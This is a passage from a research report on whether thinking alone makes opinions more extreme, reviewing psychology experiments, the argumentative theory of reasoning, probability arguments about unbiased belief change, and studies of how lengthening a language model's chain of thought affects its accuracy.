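| Right | Wrong | 5 |

Thinking helped a little here, raising the number of right answers from 20 to 25. But 70 of the 80 people who began with a wrong answer kept it, and 15 of the 25 who ended with the right answer had it from the start.

Bago and De Neys found that people kept their first answer much more often than they changed it, both in *Fast logic?* (2017) and in *The Smart System 1* (2019), which reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. People who ended up wrong had usually been wrong at first, and many of those who ended up right had already been right under time pressure. Some people corrected a wrong answer, and a few changed a right answer to a wrong one.

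These results support only part of the claim that solitary reasoning strengthens first intuitions. People do tend to keep their first answer, but keeping 5 cents is not a failure of reasoning. Bago and De Neys suggest that people whose intuition is right use the extra time to verify it. A study that counted only how often people change their minds would treat them the same as people who talk themselves into 10 cents. (Some language models also keep their first answer through a long chain of thought, and researchers have to make the same distinction there.)

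Shynkaruk and Thompson (2006), in *Confidence and accuracy in deductive reasoning*, had people judge syllogisms quickly and then again with more time. Their confidence increased even when their accuracy did not. Among these experiments, this is the closest parallel to the mere thought effect, since people received no new information and came to hold the same position more firmly. But part of the increase may come from removing the time pressure, which gave people good reason to report low confidence in their first judgment.

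More thought sometimes clearly helps. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response method with 1,635 people who judged the accuracy of news headlines. When people had time to reconsider, they believed false headlines less, while their belief in true headlines didn't fall. A separate group who answered only once, without time pressure, also believed false headlines less than people did in their rushed first answers, so the improvement did not depend on being asked twice.

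The headlines were political, so the experiment also tested whether people use deliberation to defend their own side. If they do, extra time should have made them favor headlines that suited their politics even more over those that didn't, but the gap in belief stayed the same. This is good evidence against the view that deliberation generally entrenches partisan beliefs, though some of the improvement may have come from reading the headline properly the second time.

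Prior knowledge may explain why thinking corrects belief in a false headline but not a wrong answer about the price of a ball. A reader who reconsiders a startling headline may remember that no newspaper she trusts has reported the story, whereas nothing she knows counts against 10 cents until she does the sum. This explanation fits Mercier and Landemore's review *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), which found that the harmful effects of reasoning alone shrink or disappear when people have conflicting intuitions or deliberately consider another opinion. But Bago, Rand and Pennycook did not test it, and people's knowledge about news differs from their knowledge about arithmetic puzzles in many other ways.

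### What a group adds

Discussion improves performance on the selection task much more than telling people to look for counterexamples. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), about 9 per cent of students solved it alone, compared with about 75 per cent of groups. (Mercier and Sperber give the group figure as 80 per cent.)

A group might do better simply because it is more likely to include someone who can solve the problem. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of solving it alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one solver is

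1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

So even if every solver always persuaded the rest, only 41 per cent of groups would succeed. For 75 per cent of groups to include a solver, each member would need about a 24 per cent chance of success alone. The argument is weaker at the 20 per cent solo success rate that Dawson and colleagues consider typical, because 67 per cent of groups would then include a solver, not far below the observed 75 per cent. But only 9 per cent of Moshman and Geil's students succeeded alone, so their groups probably did more than adopt an answer that one member already had.

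If only one member of a group solves a problem, that person has to persuade the others. If five people each had a 10 per cent chance of finding the right answer and voted without talking, the right answer would win a majority less than 1 per cent of the time. On a problem that most people get wrong, adding more voters makes the right answer less likely to win.

Mercier and Sperber summarize the usual result of discussion as "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, she can convince the rest. They report that in transcripts, most people change their minds only when thoroughly convinced their first answer was wrong, which suggests they aren't just deferring to whoever seems cleverest. Often no member had the whole answer at first. For example, one person may realize that the 4 card is useless, and another that the 7 card could have a vowel on its back.

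Groups can also improve on their members when nobody can prove the answer. Mercier and Landemore describe a 1989 experiment by Sniezek and Henry in which people estimated how many Americans die from various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups' estimates were more accurate than their average member's, and nearly a third of the groups outperformed their best member. Averaging guesses often reduces error without discussion, but it could not have produced many of the groups' more accurate estimates, which lay outside the range of their members' original guesses. Groups with more varied initial opinions also did better.

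People can also get these benefits without discussion. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports studies in which people competed in auctions based on the selection task. They learned as much as people in face-to-face groups and could apply some of what they had learned to new problems. The main causes were feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. Payoffs can challenge a wrong answer without an argument, because a person who loses money on it discovers that it is wrong.

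On the selection task, the number of people matters less than whether they have a reason to doubt their first answer. For the students in Dawson and colleagues' experiments, an unwelcome conclusion was enough. In a group, the reason usually comes from another member who disagrees. Groups seem to do even better than individuals faced with an unwelcome conclusion (about 75 per cent compared with about 50), although the figures come from different experiments with different versions of the task. One possible reason is that a motive to doubt gets people to look for a mistake, while another person may also point it out.

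How far this applies to politics is less clear. Everyone who attempts the selection task sees the same four cards, so members of a group can improve only by reasoning better about them. In a discussion of health care, people also tell each other facts, and Mercier and Landemore acknowledge that the available evidence can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the arguments. A dispute about health care also can't be settled by a simple check, as the card problem can.

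### When the group already agrees

If discussion helps because people disagree, it should help much less when they agree. Mercier and Sperber argue that people in a group that agrees can each offer reasons for the shared view, but none has a motive to examine those reasons, so everyone leaves with more reasons than before. When group members disagree, discussion often makes their views less extreme.

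The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued against relying on discussion in democracies because like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. In *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, Landemore and Mercier (2012) draw on the argumentative theory to reply that a group whose members do not weigh opposing arguments is not really deliberating, and that reasoning works as poorly there as it does in a solitary mind. The comparison is helpful, but their definition of deliberation makes their position too easy to defend, because any discussion that goes badly can be excluded afterwards. A fair test has to identify the groups that disagree before they start talking. In a later review of research on collaborative reasoning, Moshman acknowledges that groups are sometimes less rational than their individual members, depending partly on their size and circumstances.

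*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports that more than 200 studies had found that like-minded groups become more extreme. The usual explanations were that members hear new arguments and that they want to stay ahead of the average once they discover how widely others share their view. The paper's experiment, which Norris cites, tested whether part of the effect comes from people repeating their own opinions.

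To separate speaking from listening, Brauer and colleagues formed 35 groups of four students who were on the same side of five political issues. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, and each spoke for thirty seconds about an issue printed on a slip of paper. A fixed schedule determined who spoke to whom, so that a student might state her view on one issue six times and never on another. How often students spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it (a correlation of 0.06). The researchers added a sixth issue on which the students disagreed, because people in pilot sessions had noticed they agreed about everything and stopped taking the experiment seriously.

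Stating a view more often made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members used each other's arguments in their own reasoning. A second study tested this by telling some groups to use one another's arguments and others to avoid it. Repeating an opinion had a larger effect in the groups that reused arguments. The students in those groups repeated their own views, as a person might do alone, but they also heard other people treat their reasons as good ones.

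## Theories of why solitary thought strengthens opinions

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory is the most ambitious explanation of why solitary thought strengthens opinions, since they also use it to explain why human beings reason at all. They argue that people who think alone produce reasons that nobody tests. The same thing happens when a student repeats her view to a partner who shares it, because she meets no more resistance than she would alone.

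### From conversation to solitary thought

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" only for cases where people are aware of an argument for their conclusion. Most of the time people reach conclusions by intuition, without being aware of how they got there. For example, someone who looks for her keys in her trousers because she remembers putting them there is just trusting her memory, and Mercier and Sperber don't count this as confirmation bias. She starts to reason when her husband insists the keys are in her jacket and she has to explain why they can't be.

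The theory starts from the premise that reasoning serves communication between people. Listeners learn a great deal from what others tell them, but a speaker may be lying or mistaken, so they consider how competent and well-meaning he is and compare what he says with what they already believe. This protects them, but it also leads them to reject some surprising truths. When listeners won't take a speaker's word for something, he can show them that it follows from things they already accept. According to Mercier and Sperber, this is the main reason why the ability to reason evolved and lasted. They accept that reasoning has other uses, just as people can run on feet that are better adapted to walking.

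The next premise is that a speaker gains by finding support for his own side. A man who wants his companions to cross the river here needs reasons for crossing here. Landemore and Mercier add that he has little cause to check whether his claim is true while he looks for arguments, because he already believes it. If reasoning is a tool for persuading people, confirmation bias is part of how it works. The bias should then affect how people produce arguments but not how they evaluate them, and when people want to rebut a claim, it should lead them to look for arguments against it.

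Listeners check a speaker's arguments, and they have an incentive to judge fairly because they lose both by accepting a bad argument and by ignoring a good one. Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, in which students heard arguments for a new university exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as evidence that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one, while others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students do. Students whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. If people judge arguments this well, a group can divide the work, with each member arguing for one plan while the others look for its faults.

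People who think alone lack this check, but they still prepare for arguments they expect to have. Mercier and Sperber think people do this mainly for beliefs that others might challenge. Someone who finds good reasons for her opinion is ready to defend it. If she finds none, she may retreat to a weaker position that is easier to defend. In this theory, thinking can therefore also make an opinion less extreme, which could explain why attitudes moved back towards neutral when people had five minutes to think and ran out of supporting thoughts.

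Mercier and Landemore distinguish reasoning from deliberating. In their definition, people deliberate when they use reasoning to gather and evaluate arguments both for and against a claim. A woman who lies awake collecting arguments for moving to the coast is reasoning, but she isn't deliberating. To deliberate, she would also have to make the case for staying and give it a real chance to change her mind, rather than think of objections only to refute them. She could do this alone, but Mercier and Landemore expect that solitary thought will usually be one-sided, because nobody is there to argue the other side.

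In a later book, *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber proposed a second social function for reasoning, to justify ourselves to others. They also argued that people are lazy as well as biased when they produce arguments, but much more demanding when they judge other people's. This laziness does little harm in conversation, because a speaker can offer the first reason that comes to mind and improve on it if the listener objects. A person thinking alone has no one to object and may settle for that first reason.

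### What the commentators disputed

The journal that published the theory in 2011 printed it with commentaries by other researchers, and between them they challenged every premise.

Robert Sternberg imagines two people who disagree about whether a threat, such as a bear, is real. Both argue well, but the one who is right survives. He concludes that reasoning helps people survive by being accurate rather than persuasive. One answer is that people usually detect bears by perception and intuition, without needing an argument. Mercier and Sperber also agree that listeners benefit from arguments only because good arguments tend to lead to true conclusions. If they didn't, listeners would do best to ignore arguments, and speakers would gain nothing by making them.

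John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky doubt that listeners are good enough at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. They cite a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan, in which children discussed science problems that most children get wrong. Children with wrong answers were more confident than those who reasoned better, and their peers found them more persuasive. This is strong evidence against the idea that listeners reliably catch bad arguments. Groups do much better on the selection task, perhaps because anyone can see which cards are right once somebody explains why. A child who hears two explanations of why things float may not be able to tell which is right.

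Other commentators accept that reasoning began as a tool for arguing but think people now use it for other purposes. Jonathan Evans gives the example of politicians, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who saw private reasoning as a conversation people have learned to have with themselves. Its purpose could still be to reach new conclusions. They concede that someone with that purpose would have no good reason to look for support rather than objections, so some forms of confirmation bias fit Mercier and Sperber's theory better.

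An explanation of the mere thought effect should establish whether people who are alone still reason as if they had to persuade somebody, but it doesn't need to establish how reasoning evolved.

Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson point out that a speaker who wants to win an argument should anticipate objections. If so, one-sided thinking is a fault even in someone who only wants to persuade. Mercier and Landemore argue, however, that anticipating objections is useful mainly in formal debates, when people have time to prepare. In ordinary conversation, they say, it is easier to leave objections to the other person, who is usually better placed to think of them. This is a reasonable account of conversation, but someone thinking alone before an argument also has time to prepare and so should be looking for objections. One-sided solitary thought is therefore hard to explain as preparation for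 an argument.

Maralee Harrell questions another claim, that people evaluate arguments fairly. She cites research in which people mistook harmless repetition for circular argument, and reasoned less well when they took part in an argument than when they watched one. Mercier and Sperber explain a similar failure in the death-penalty experiment by saying that students who were supposed to evaluate the studies were mostly producing arguments against the one they disliked. That may be true, but if every unfair judgment counts as producing an argument, no experiment could show that evaluation is biased. To test the claim, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as evaluation, for example by asking for a judgment before people have time to think of a reply.

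Finally, people may have some ability to check their own reasoning when alone. Wim De Neys reports that people take longer over problems in which their intuitive answer conflicts with logic, even though they often get them wrong, and that brain areas involved in detecting conflict become active when they do. They seem to notice a problem and give the wrong answer anyway. Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had middle-school pupils argue with one another electronically over many months. When the pupils later wrote essays alone on a new topic, they discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides more often than a comparison group from the same school. Mercier and Sperber had been pessimistic about teaching individuals to overcome confirmation bias. Kuhn's pupils did learn to do some of the checking themselves, but they learned by arguing with other people, which is consistent with the rest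 of the theory.

### A stranger nobody will ask about

The argumentative theory has the most difficulty explaining the simplest experiment. Mercier and Sperber predict that genuine confirmation bias "should occur only in argumentative situations", but Tesser and Cowan's students polarized after reading four adjectives about an invented man. The students had no obvious reason to expect anyone to challenge their opinion of him, because nobody else knew him and their opinion had no consequences.

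One possible defence is that people prepare arguments out of habit. Mercier and Sperber say that the processes that steer reasoning are mostly unconscious, so the students could have prepared for an argument without expecting one. But if people prepare whether or not they expect an argument, the theory no longer predicts when the bias will occur and loses its main advantage over explanations that don't involve an audience.

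Tesser and Cowan's procedure offers a better defence. After rating each stranger for the second time, the students had to write down their thoughts about him. From the second stranger onwards, they knew to expect this and may have spent the ninety seconds preparing what to write. This gave them an audience of sorts, though they didn't have to defend an opinion. If having an audience mattered, thought should have had less effect on ratings of the first stranger than on ratings of the other three.

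Keith Frankish suggests that people who reason in private are addressing their future selves. In his view, they like to have settled opinions, so they collect reasons that will help them resist changing their minds later. This could explain why people think of arguments for political views that they never discuss. It is less convincing as an explanation of how students rated the man on the card, because few of them probably cared whether they would still rate him +3 the following week.

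Justifying something to oneself may also differ from justifying it to others. Suppose a shop sells a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. If it adds a third beer that costs more than the better one but tastes no better, more people choose the better one, apparently because they can now justify it as good value. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb report that this effect grew when people had to justify their choice to others. It disappeared when the experimenters prompted people to think about regret, which Connolly and Reb interpret as a demand to justify the choice to oneself. If they are right, a future self may be a more critical audience than Frankish assumes.

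Fenna Poletiek proposes that how people reason depends on what they could lose from each kind of mistake. Someone who would suffer more from wrongly giving up a belief than from wrongly keeping it should favour evidence that supports it. This works well for the students who learned that people with their personality type might die early. It doesn't explain why anyone would polarize about an imaginary stranger, since they would lose nothing from either mistake.

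Tesser and Cowan's finding about the number of adjectives is another problem for Mercier and Sperber's theory. Citing the experiment on fashion and football, Mercier and Sperber write that thinking polarizes attitudes only when people are knowledgeable. But Tesser and Cowan's students polarized when they knew four adjectives describing a man, and the effect disappeared when they knew eight. Eight adjectives should give someone preparing a defence more to work with. Both groups knew a lot about people in general, so that knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

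### Consistency and limited memory

In Tesser's theory, people add, reinterpret and drop thoughts until their thoughts fit their first evaluation, which they can do without an audience. This pressure towards consistent beliefs would affect opinions of imaginary strangers as much as opinions of politicians. The theory also explains why thought had an effect with four adjectives but not with eight.

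Another rival explanation is that working memory can hold and process only a small amount of information at once. A student picturing a stranger as charming dinner company may have no capacity left to picture the same man as a bore. Mercier and Sperber reject this explanation for logic problems, because people readily look for counterexamples to conclusions they find absurd.

In a 2008 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno, participants could give themselves a short, enjoyable task and leave a long, hard one to somebody else, or let a computer decide. Those who took the easy task rated their own behaviour as fairer than the people left with the hard one did. The gap disappeared when participants made the ratings while their minds were busy with something else. It seems that people needed some mental capacity to think of excuses. If they had excused themselves because they lacked the capacity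 to consider both sides, keeping their minds busy should have widened the gap.

The experiment concerned people's judgments of their own conduct, so it is weak evidence about judgments of strangers presented on cards. Researchers could distinguish between the three explanations more directly by changing one thing at a time in Tesser and Cowan's experiment. The table shows what effect thought should have under each explanation.

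| Change to the experiment | Argumentative theory | Pressure towards consistency | Limited working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learn that nobody will ever see or ask about their ratings | Smaller effect | No change | No change |
| Students must remember a string of digits while they think | Smaller effect, because arguments take effort | Smaller effect, if fitting beliefs together takes effort | Larger effect |
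| The adjectives on each card strongly imply one another | No clear prediction | Larger effect | No clear prediction |

The most useful test would be to have students think in complete privacy, because only the argumentative theory implies that privacy should matter. If privacy made no difference, the theory's supporters could still say that the students were preparing to justify their opinions to themselves later.

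Experiments on accountability (having to justify oneself to others) don't settle the question. Mercier and Sperber expect accountability to strengthen an opinion that a person has already stated. Mercier and Landemore recommend it for getting people who reason alone to consider other views. Both could be right if people look for a defence once they have committed to an opinion, but before that look for a position that will survive criticism. In Lu's review, expecting to have to defend an opinion weakened polarization. To use such results as evidence, researchers would have to specify beforehand how committed people were and what they knew about their audience.

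On present evidence, pressure towards consistency better explains why opinions of the strangers became more extreme. The argumentative theory is more plausible for politics, where people expect to defend their opinions, and it better explains why like-minded groups also polarize. The two theories are compatible. A woman may come to dislike a senator partly because one bad impression leads her to form others, and partly because she is rehearsing what she will say to her brother about him.

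### How an unbiased thinker can polarize

People can also polarize because they have thought well, although these explanations all attribute polarization to some bias or limitation. Probability theory provides a way to tell the two causes apart, at least for beliefs that people can express as probabilities.

Suppose a woman gives a claim a probability of p₀ and will give it p₁ after thinking. If she reasons without bias, she can't predict the direction of her own next change. Her expected later belief equals her present one:

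E[p₁] = p₀.

Mathematicians call this the martingale property, a term from gambling. In a fair game, a player's expected wealth after the next bet equals his current wealth. Similarly, the woman may expect to change her mind, even by a lot, but the possible rises and falls in her confidence must balance when weighted by their probabilities.

The property follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Call the claim H, and let R mean that she thinks of a good reason to believe it. Then

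P(H) = P(R) × P(H given R) + P(not R) × P(H given not R).

The left side is her present belief. The right side is the average of the two beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one.

Now take 100 people, each of whom gives a different claim a probability of 0.8. They think for a while, and 80 of them rise to 0.95 while the other 20 fall to 0.2. Their average belief is

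(80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.8,

exactly what it was before. Yet 80 per cent of them have polarized. The people who lost confidence were a quarter as numerous as those who gained it, but they moved four times as far.

All this movement could be an improvement. Suppose the claim is true for 76 of the 80 people whose confidence rose and for 4 of the 20 whose confidence fell. They were well calibrated before they thought, since 80 of the 100 claims are true, and they still are afterwards, but they are now better at telling true claims from false ones. Their average Brier score, the measure of forecasting error used in the rain example, falls from 0.16 to 0.07.

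The share who polarize can be even higher without any bias. If everyone starts at 0.8 and those who gain confidence rise to 0.81 while those who lose it fall to 0, the average stays the same when nearly 99 per cent of people polarize. The share can also be low in a biased group. If 40 people out of 100 rise from 0.8 to 1 and the other 60 fall to 0.75, the average rises to 0.85 even though only 40 per cent have polarized. Researchers can therefore prove bias by showing that the average moved in the initial direction, but not by counting polarized attitudes.

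Even an average shift is good evidence only if people think about many unrelated claims. Suppose that 100 people are 80 per cent sure that 91 is not a prime number. They think about it, notice that 7 × 13 = 91, and become certain. Their average rises from 0.8 to 1, but nobody has been biased, because they have all found the same correct reason. With many different claims, some people should find decisive reasons against what they believed, and an unbiased group's gains and losses should roughly cancel. (He and colleagues built their Martingale Score for language models on this idea.)

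### Counting the strangers again

Tesser and Cowan's main measure was a count of this kind. They did not discuss the martingale property, so applying it to their experiment is this report's inference. The property implies that the gap of 13 percentage points between thinkers and distracted students does not show that thinkers were biased. Thinking may have moved many ratings slightly outward and a few far inward, while the quiz left more ratings unchanged.

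Using a count to limit the influence of large swings made sense for the study's purpose, which was to find out whether thought usually polarizes an attitude. But a test for bias has to account for the size of each swing, because a few large swings inward could balance a larger number of small movements outward.

The averages are therefore more informative here. Across both decks, thinkers moved an average of about 0.2 of a point further in their initial direction, while distracted students moved about 0.23 of a point back toward the middle of the scale. The thinkers' shift is some sign of bias, but it comes entirely from the four-adjective deck, and the experiment was small.

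It is also doubtful how far the rule applies to liking, which is not a probability. People can expect to like something more in future without making a mistake. For example, someone who knows that new albums always grow on her doesn't have to like this one more today. Tesser and Cowan asked how much the students liked the man. The rule would apply if the student's +3 were instead an estimate of something definite, such as how much he would enjoy an evening with the man, because unbiased estimates don't drift predictably either. An average also treats every step on the scale as equal, but the step from +6 to +7 may represent a bigger change of feeling than the step from +3 to +4.

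Thinking also differs from receiving ordinary new evidence. The proof assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so she could learn nothing by thinking. People who work out that 91 is 7 × 13 have learned something, even though they already knew how to multiply. It seems reasonable to require that they shouldn't be able to predict which way such discoveries will move their opinions, but the proof doesn't cover this kind of learning.

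### Philosophical defences of polarization

Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that people can polarize predictably, or move in opposite directions on the same evidence, without being irrational.

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considers people who read mixed evidence and look harder at the studies they disagree with, and so find more flaws and alternative explanations in them. Kelly argues that these discoveries are part of the readers' evidence, so the readers may be right to give the unwelcome studies less weight. He also thinks it can be reasonable to look harder at a result that conflicts with what one has good grounds to believe, as scientists do with anomalies. The first argument extends naturally to solitary thought, since a person who thinks of a good reason for her opinion has a reason she did not have before.

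Someone who spends ten minutes thinking of arguments for her own side should expect to find some. She knows, or could know, that she looked only for arguments on that side, so she should discount them accordingly. If she doesn't, her confidence will tend to rise whether or not she is right. Similarly, an editor who checks for errors only in the articles she disagrees with will find real ones, and should count them against those articles. But she shouldn't conclude that the articles she agrees with have fewer errors, because she hasn't checked them.

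In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp used probability models to show how the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a critic pans a restaurant. Ann thinks he pans 80 per cent of bad restaurants and 20 per cent of good ones. Ben thinks the critic's taste is so poor that he pans 20 per cent of bad restaurants and 80 per cent of good ones. If Ann starts out giving the restaurant a 40 per cent chance of being good and Ben gives it 60 per cent, the review should lower Ann's estimate to 14 per cent and raise Ben's to 86 per cent. Both follow the rules of probability, but they disagree more after the review because they trust the critic differently.

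This shows that polarization can be rational, but not that people who polarize in experiments reason like Ann and Ben. Researchers can often find background beliefs that would make a change of opinion look sensible, so they should measure those beliefs separately. The example also satisfies the martingale property, because neither could have predicted before reading the review which way it would move them. And the review is new evidence, which people in mere-thought experiments don't get.

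Kevin Dorst's defence, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), comes closest to the mere thought effect. He argues that the martingale property can fail for rational people when their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they can't be sure how they should respond to it. In one of his examples, someone sees a string such as P?A?ET and has a few seconds to decide whether it can be completed to make an English word. If she thinks of "planet", she knows the answer. If she thinks of nothing, either there is no word or she has missed it, and she may not know how much her failure should count against there being a word.

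The effect on her average confidence is easy to calculate. Suppose half of 100 puzzles have a solution and she finds half of those, so she solves 25. Among the 75 she doesn't solve, 25 have a solution that she missed, so she should give each of them a probability of one third. Her average confidence that a puzzle has a solution would then be

(25 × 1 + 75 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.5,

which is where it began. But suppose she isn't sure how good she is at these puzzles, and gives the unsolved ones a probability of 0.4. Her average rises to 0.55. Searching for a word has made her predictably more confident that there is one, although nobody has told her anything new.

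Searching for reasons works in much the same way. A person who looks for arguments in favour of her opinion knows when she has found a good one, but when she finds none, she may blame her memory or lack of time. Dorst argues that such searches can be rational because each one can be expected to make her beliefs more accurate, even though a long series of searches on the same side will predictably push her beliefs in one direction.

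A critic can reply that the drift in the puzzle comes from an ordinary error, because the solver should have given the unsolved puzzles a probability of one third and could have learned this from a record of her past attempts. Dorst's defence is strongest for people who have no such record, and few people have one for their opinions about politicians or colleagues. The defence also depends on why she searches only one side. If she expects to find clearer answers there, the search may be a sensible use of her time, but if she wants to keep her opinion, the result is hard to call rational. Feedback would help to test the account, since people who learn how often they miss good arguments should drift less than people who never find out.

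## Experiments that lengthen a language model's reasoning

An experimenter can count the tokens in a language model's chain of thought, whereas a psychologist who gives people three minutes to think can't measure how much thinking they do. Researchers have used three methods to test whether a model's answers change as its chain of thought gets longer: sorting answers by how long the model happened to reason, setting a reasoning budget, and forcing the model to continue when it is about to stop.

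Sorting answers by length is the easiest method, but it misleads because models write longer answers to hard questions. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on maths-competition problems and graduate-level science questions. The models wrote more on the problems they more often got wrong. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of easy problems and 30 per cent of hard ones however long it reasons, and always writes more on the hard ones. Its long answers will be right a third as often as its short ones, even though length doesn't affect its accuracy.

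Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't fully isolate the effect of length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model retry each of 30 maths problems until an attempt came in under a length limit. (At the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 tries.) Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit to 16,000 tokens. Yet when they directly controlled how long the same model reasoned about the same problems, accuracy rose with length. They suggest that short attempts tend to be those where the model started with the right approach, while long ones contain false starts and backtracking. If so, a false start causes both the extra length and the wrong answer.

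The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to how much work a problem needs. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the model's training data.

Setting a budget or forcing the model to continue avoids much of this, because the experimenter decides the length, as when psychologists randomly assign people to think for one minute or three. But models don't always use the budget they get.

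### Making a model wait

Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model, s1-32B, on only 1,000 questions, each with a chain of thought written by one of Google's models. They cut the model's reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends the chain of thought, which forced it to answer. They lengthened the reasoning by stopping the model from producing that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

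On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, forced continuation raised the model's score from 50 to 57 per cent. The exam has 30 problems, so the model solved 17 instead of 15. If continuing had changed only two results, and each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, the model would have gained two problems by chance one time in four.

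The choice of word also mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues forced the model to continue twice, adding "Wait" each time, it solved one more AIME problem than it did without forced continuation. Adding "Hmm" or "Alternatively" didn't change the AIME score. Blocking the marker without adding a word didn't change it either, but lowered accuracy on 500 other maths problems from 93.0 to 90.2 per cent. The number of extra tokens therefore can't fully explain the results. The gains also levelled off by the sixth continuation, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

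Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that s1's accuracy rises with length mostly because cutting its reasoning short lowers it. All four models that Wu cut off early, including two not trained on long chains of thought, did worse as the limit came down. These results show that the models needed more reasoning than the lower limits allowed, but not that reasoning past the point where they would normally stop would have helped.

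Wu then added "Wait" to several models' responses on the same exam. s1's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because it kept changing its answer to a single problem. For the other models, Wu averaged the results over repeated runs. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Right at first | Right after one "Wait" | Right after two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
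|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 |
| R1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 98.9 |

The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-72B, was three more right answers out of 90. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87 per cent of the time, often after an opening such as "let's carefully re-check this". Hu and colleagues cite similar evidence that reflection within a chain of thought mostly confirms the answer the model already reached.

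Like the people who answered the bat-and-ball problem twice, these models mostly kept their first answer, and it again matters whether that answer was right. The last model in the table started with 78 per cent right, so most of the answers it kept were correct. Qwen2.5-32B started with only 13 per cent right and kept 86 per cent of its answers, so at least 72 per cent of all its answers were wrong and stayed the same. It may have kept them because it couldn't solve the problems, rather than because it was biased in favour of its first answer.

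Wu accepts that longer reasoning can help. When developers train a model such as DeepSeek-R1 by rewarding right answers, its chains of thought grow longer as its accuracy improves. The model learns when and how to use the extra tokens, which it can't learn from a word inserted into its reasoning.

### Better answers or more varied ones

In the 2025 paper *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues ask whether apparent gains from longer reasoning come from better reasoning or only from wider variation in the answers. Wider variation alone could produce a gain. Suppose the right answer is 12, and a model's answers follow a bell curve centred on 10. The table shows how often the answer, rounded to the nearest whole number, is right.

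| Standard deviation of the answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 9% |

The average answer stays two away from the truth throughout. Doubling the spread of the answers doubles the accuracy, and doubling it again brings the accuracy back down. So if longer reasoning only spread answers out, accuracy could rise and then fall without the model reasoning any better.

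Answers to contest problems don't really follow a bell curve, but researchers could test the idea by asking a model the same question many times at each reasoning length. If longer reasoning improves the model's method, its most common answer should be right more often, but if it only adds variety, the most common answer should stay the same. Muennighoff and colleagues can't tell which is happening from their main results, because they took one answer per problem and used a setting that removes randomness.

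Agarwal and colleagues collected repeated answers, but they sorted them by length instead of controlling length. They used only problems on which a model had produced both short and long chains. This reduces the influence of difficulty, but it doesn't remove the influence of wrong turns. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 61 per cent of the time with short chains and 48 per cent with long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right 22 per cent of the time with short chains and 45 per cent with long ones. Wrong turns should make long chains look worse than they are, so they could partly explain DeepSeek-R1's result but can't easily explain Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B's result is therefore stronger evidence that length helps than DeepSeek-R1's is that length hurts. On easy problems, all eight models did better with short chains.

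Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their training. They divide the six reasoning models into three that do better with short chains at every level of difficulty and three that do better with long ones on hard problems. The division is not sharp, because two models in the first group did equally well with short and long chains on hard problems, and one in the second group gained a single percentage point from long ones. If a user can run a model several times, Agarwal and colleagues recommend taking the most common answer, which is usually more accurate than relying on the longest chains.

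### An apple and an orange

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, DeepSeek R1 and two from the Qwen family.

One of their questions begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. In between, the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant statements, such as the probability that one of the fruits is a particular variety. In another version, they inserted snippets of computer code. There were 2,500 questions of each kind, and the answer was always 2.

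Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In what they call controlled overthinking, they gave most models a token limit and an instruction such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. In natural overthinking, they didn't mention length, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

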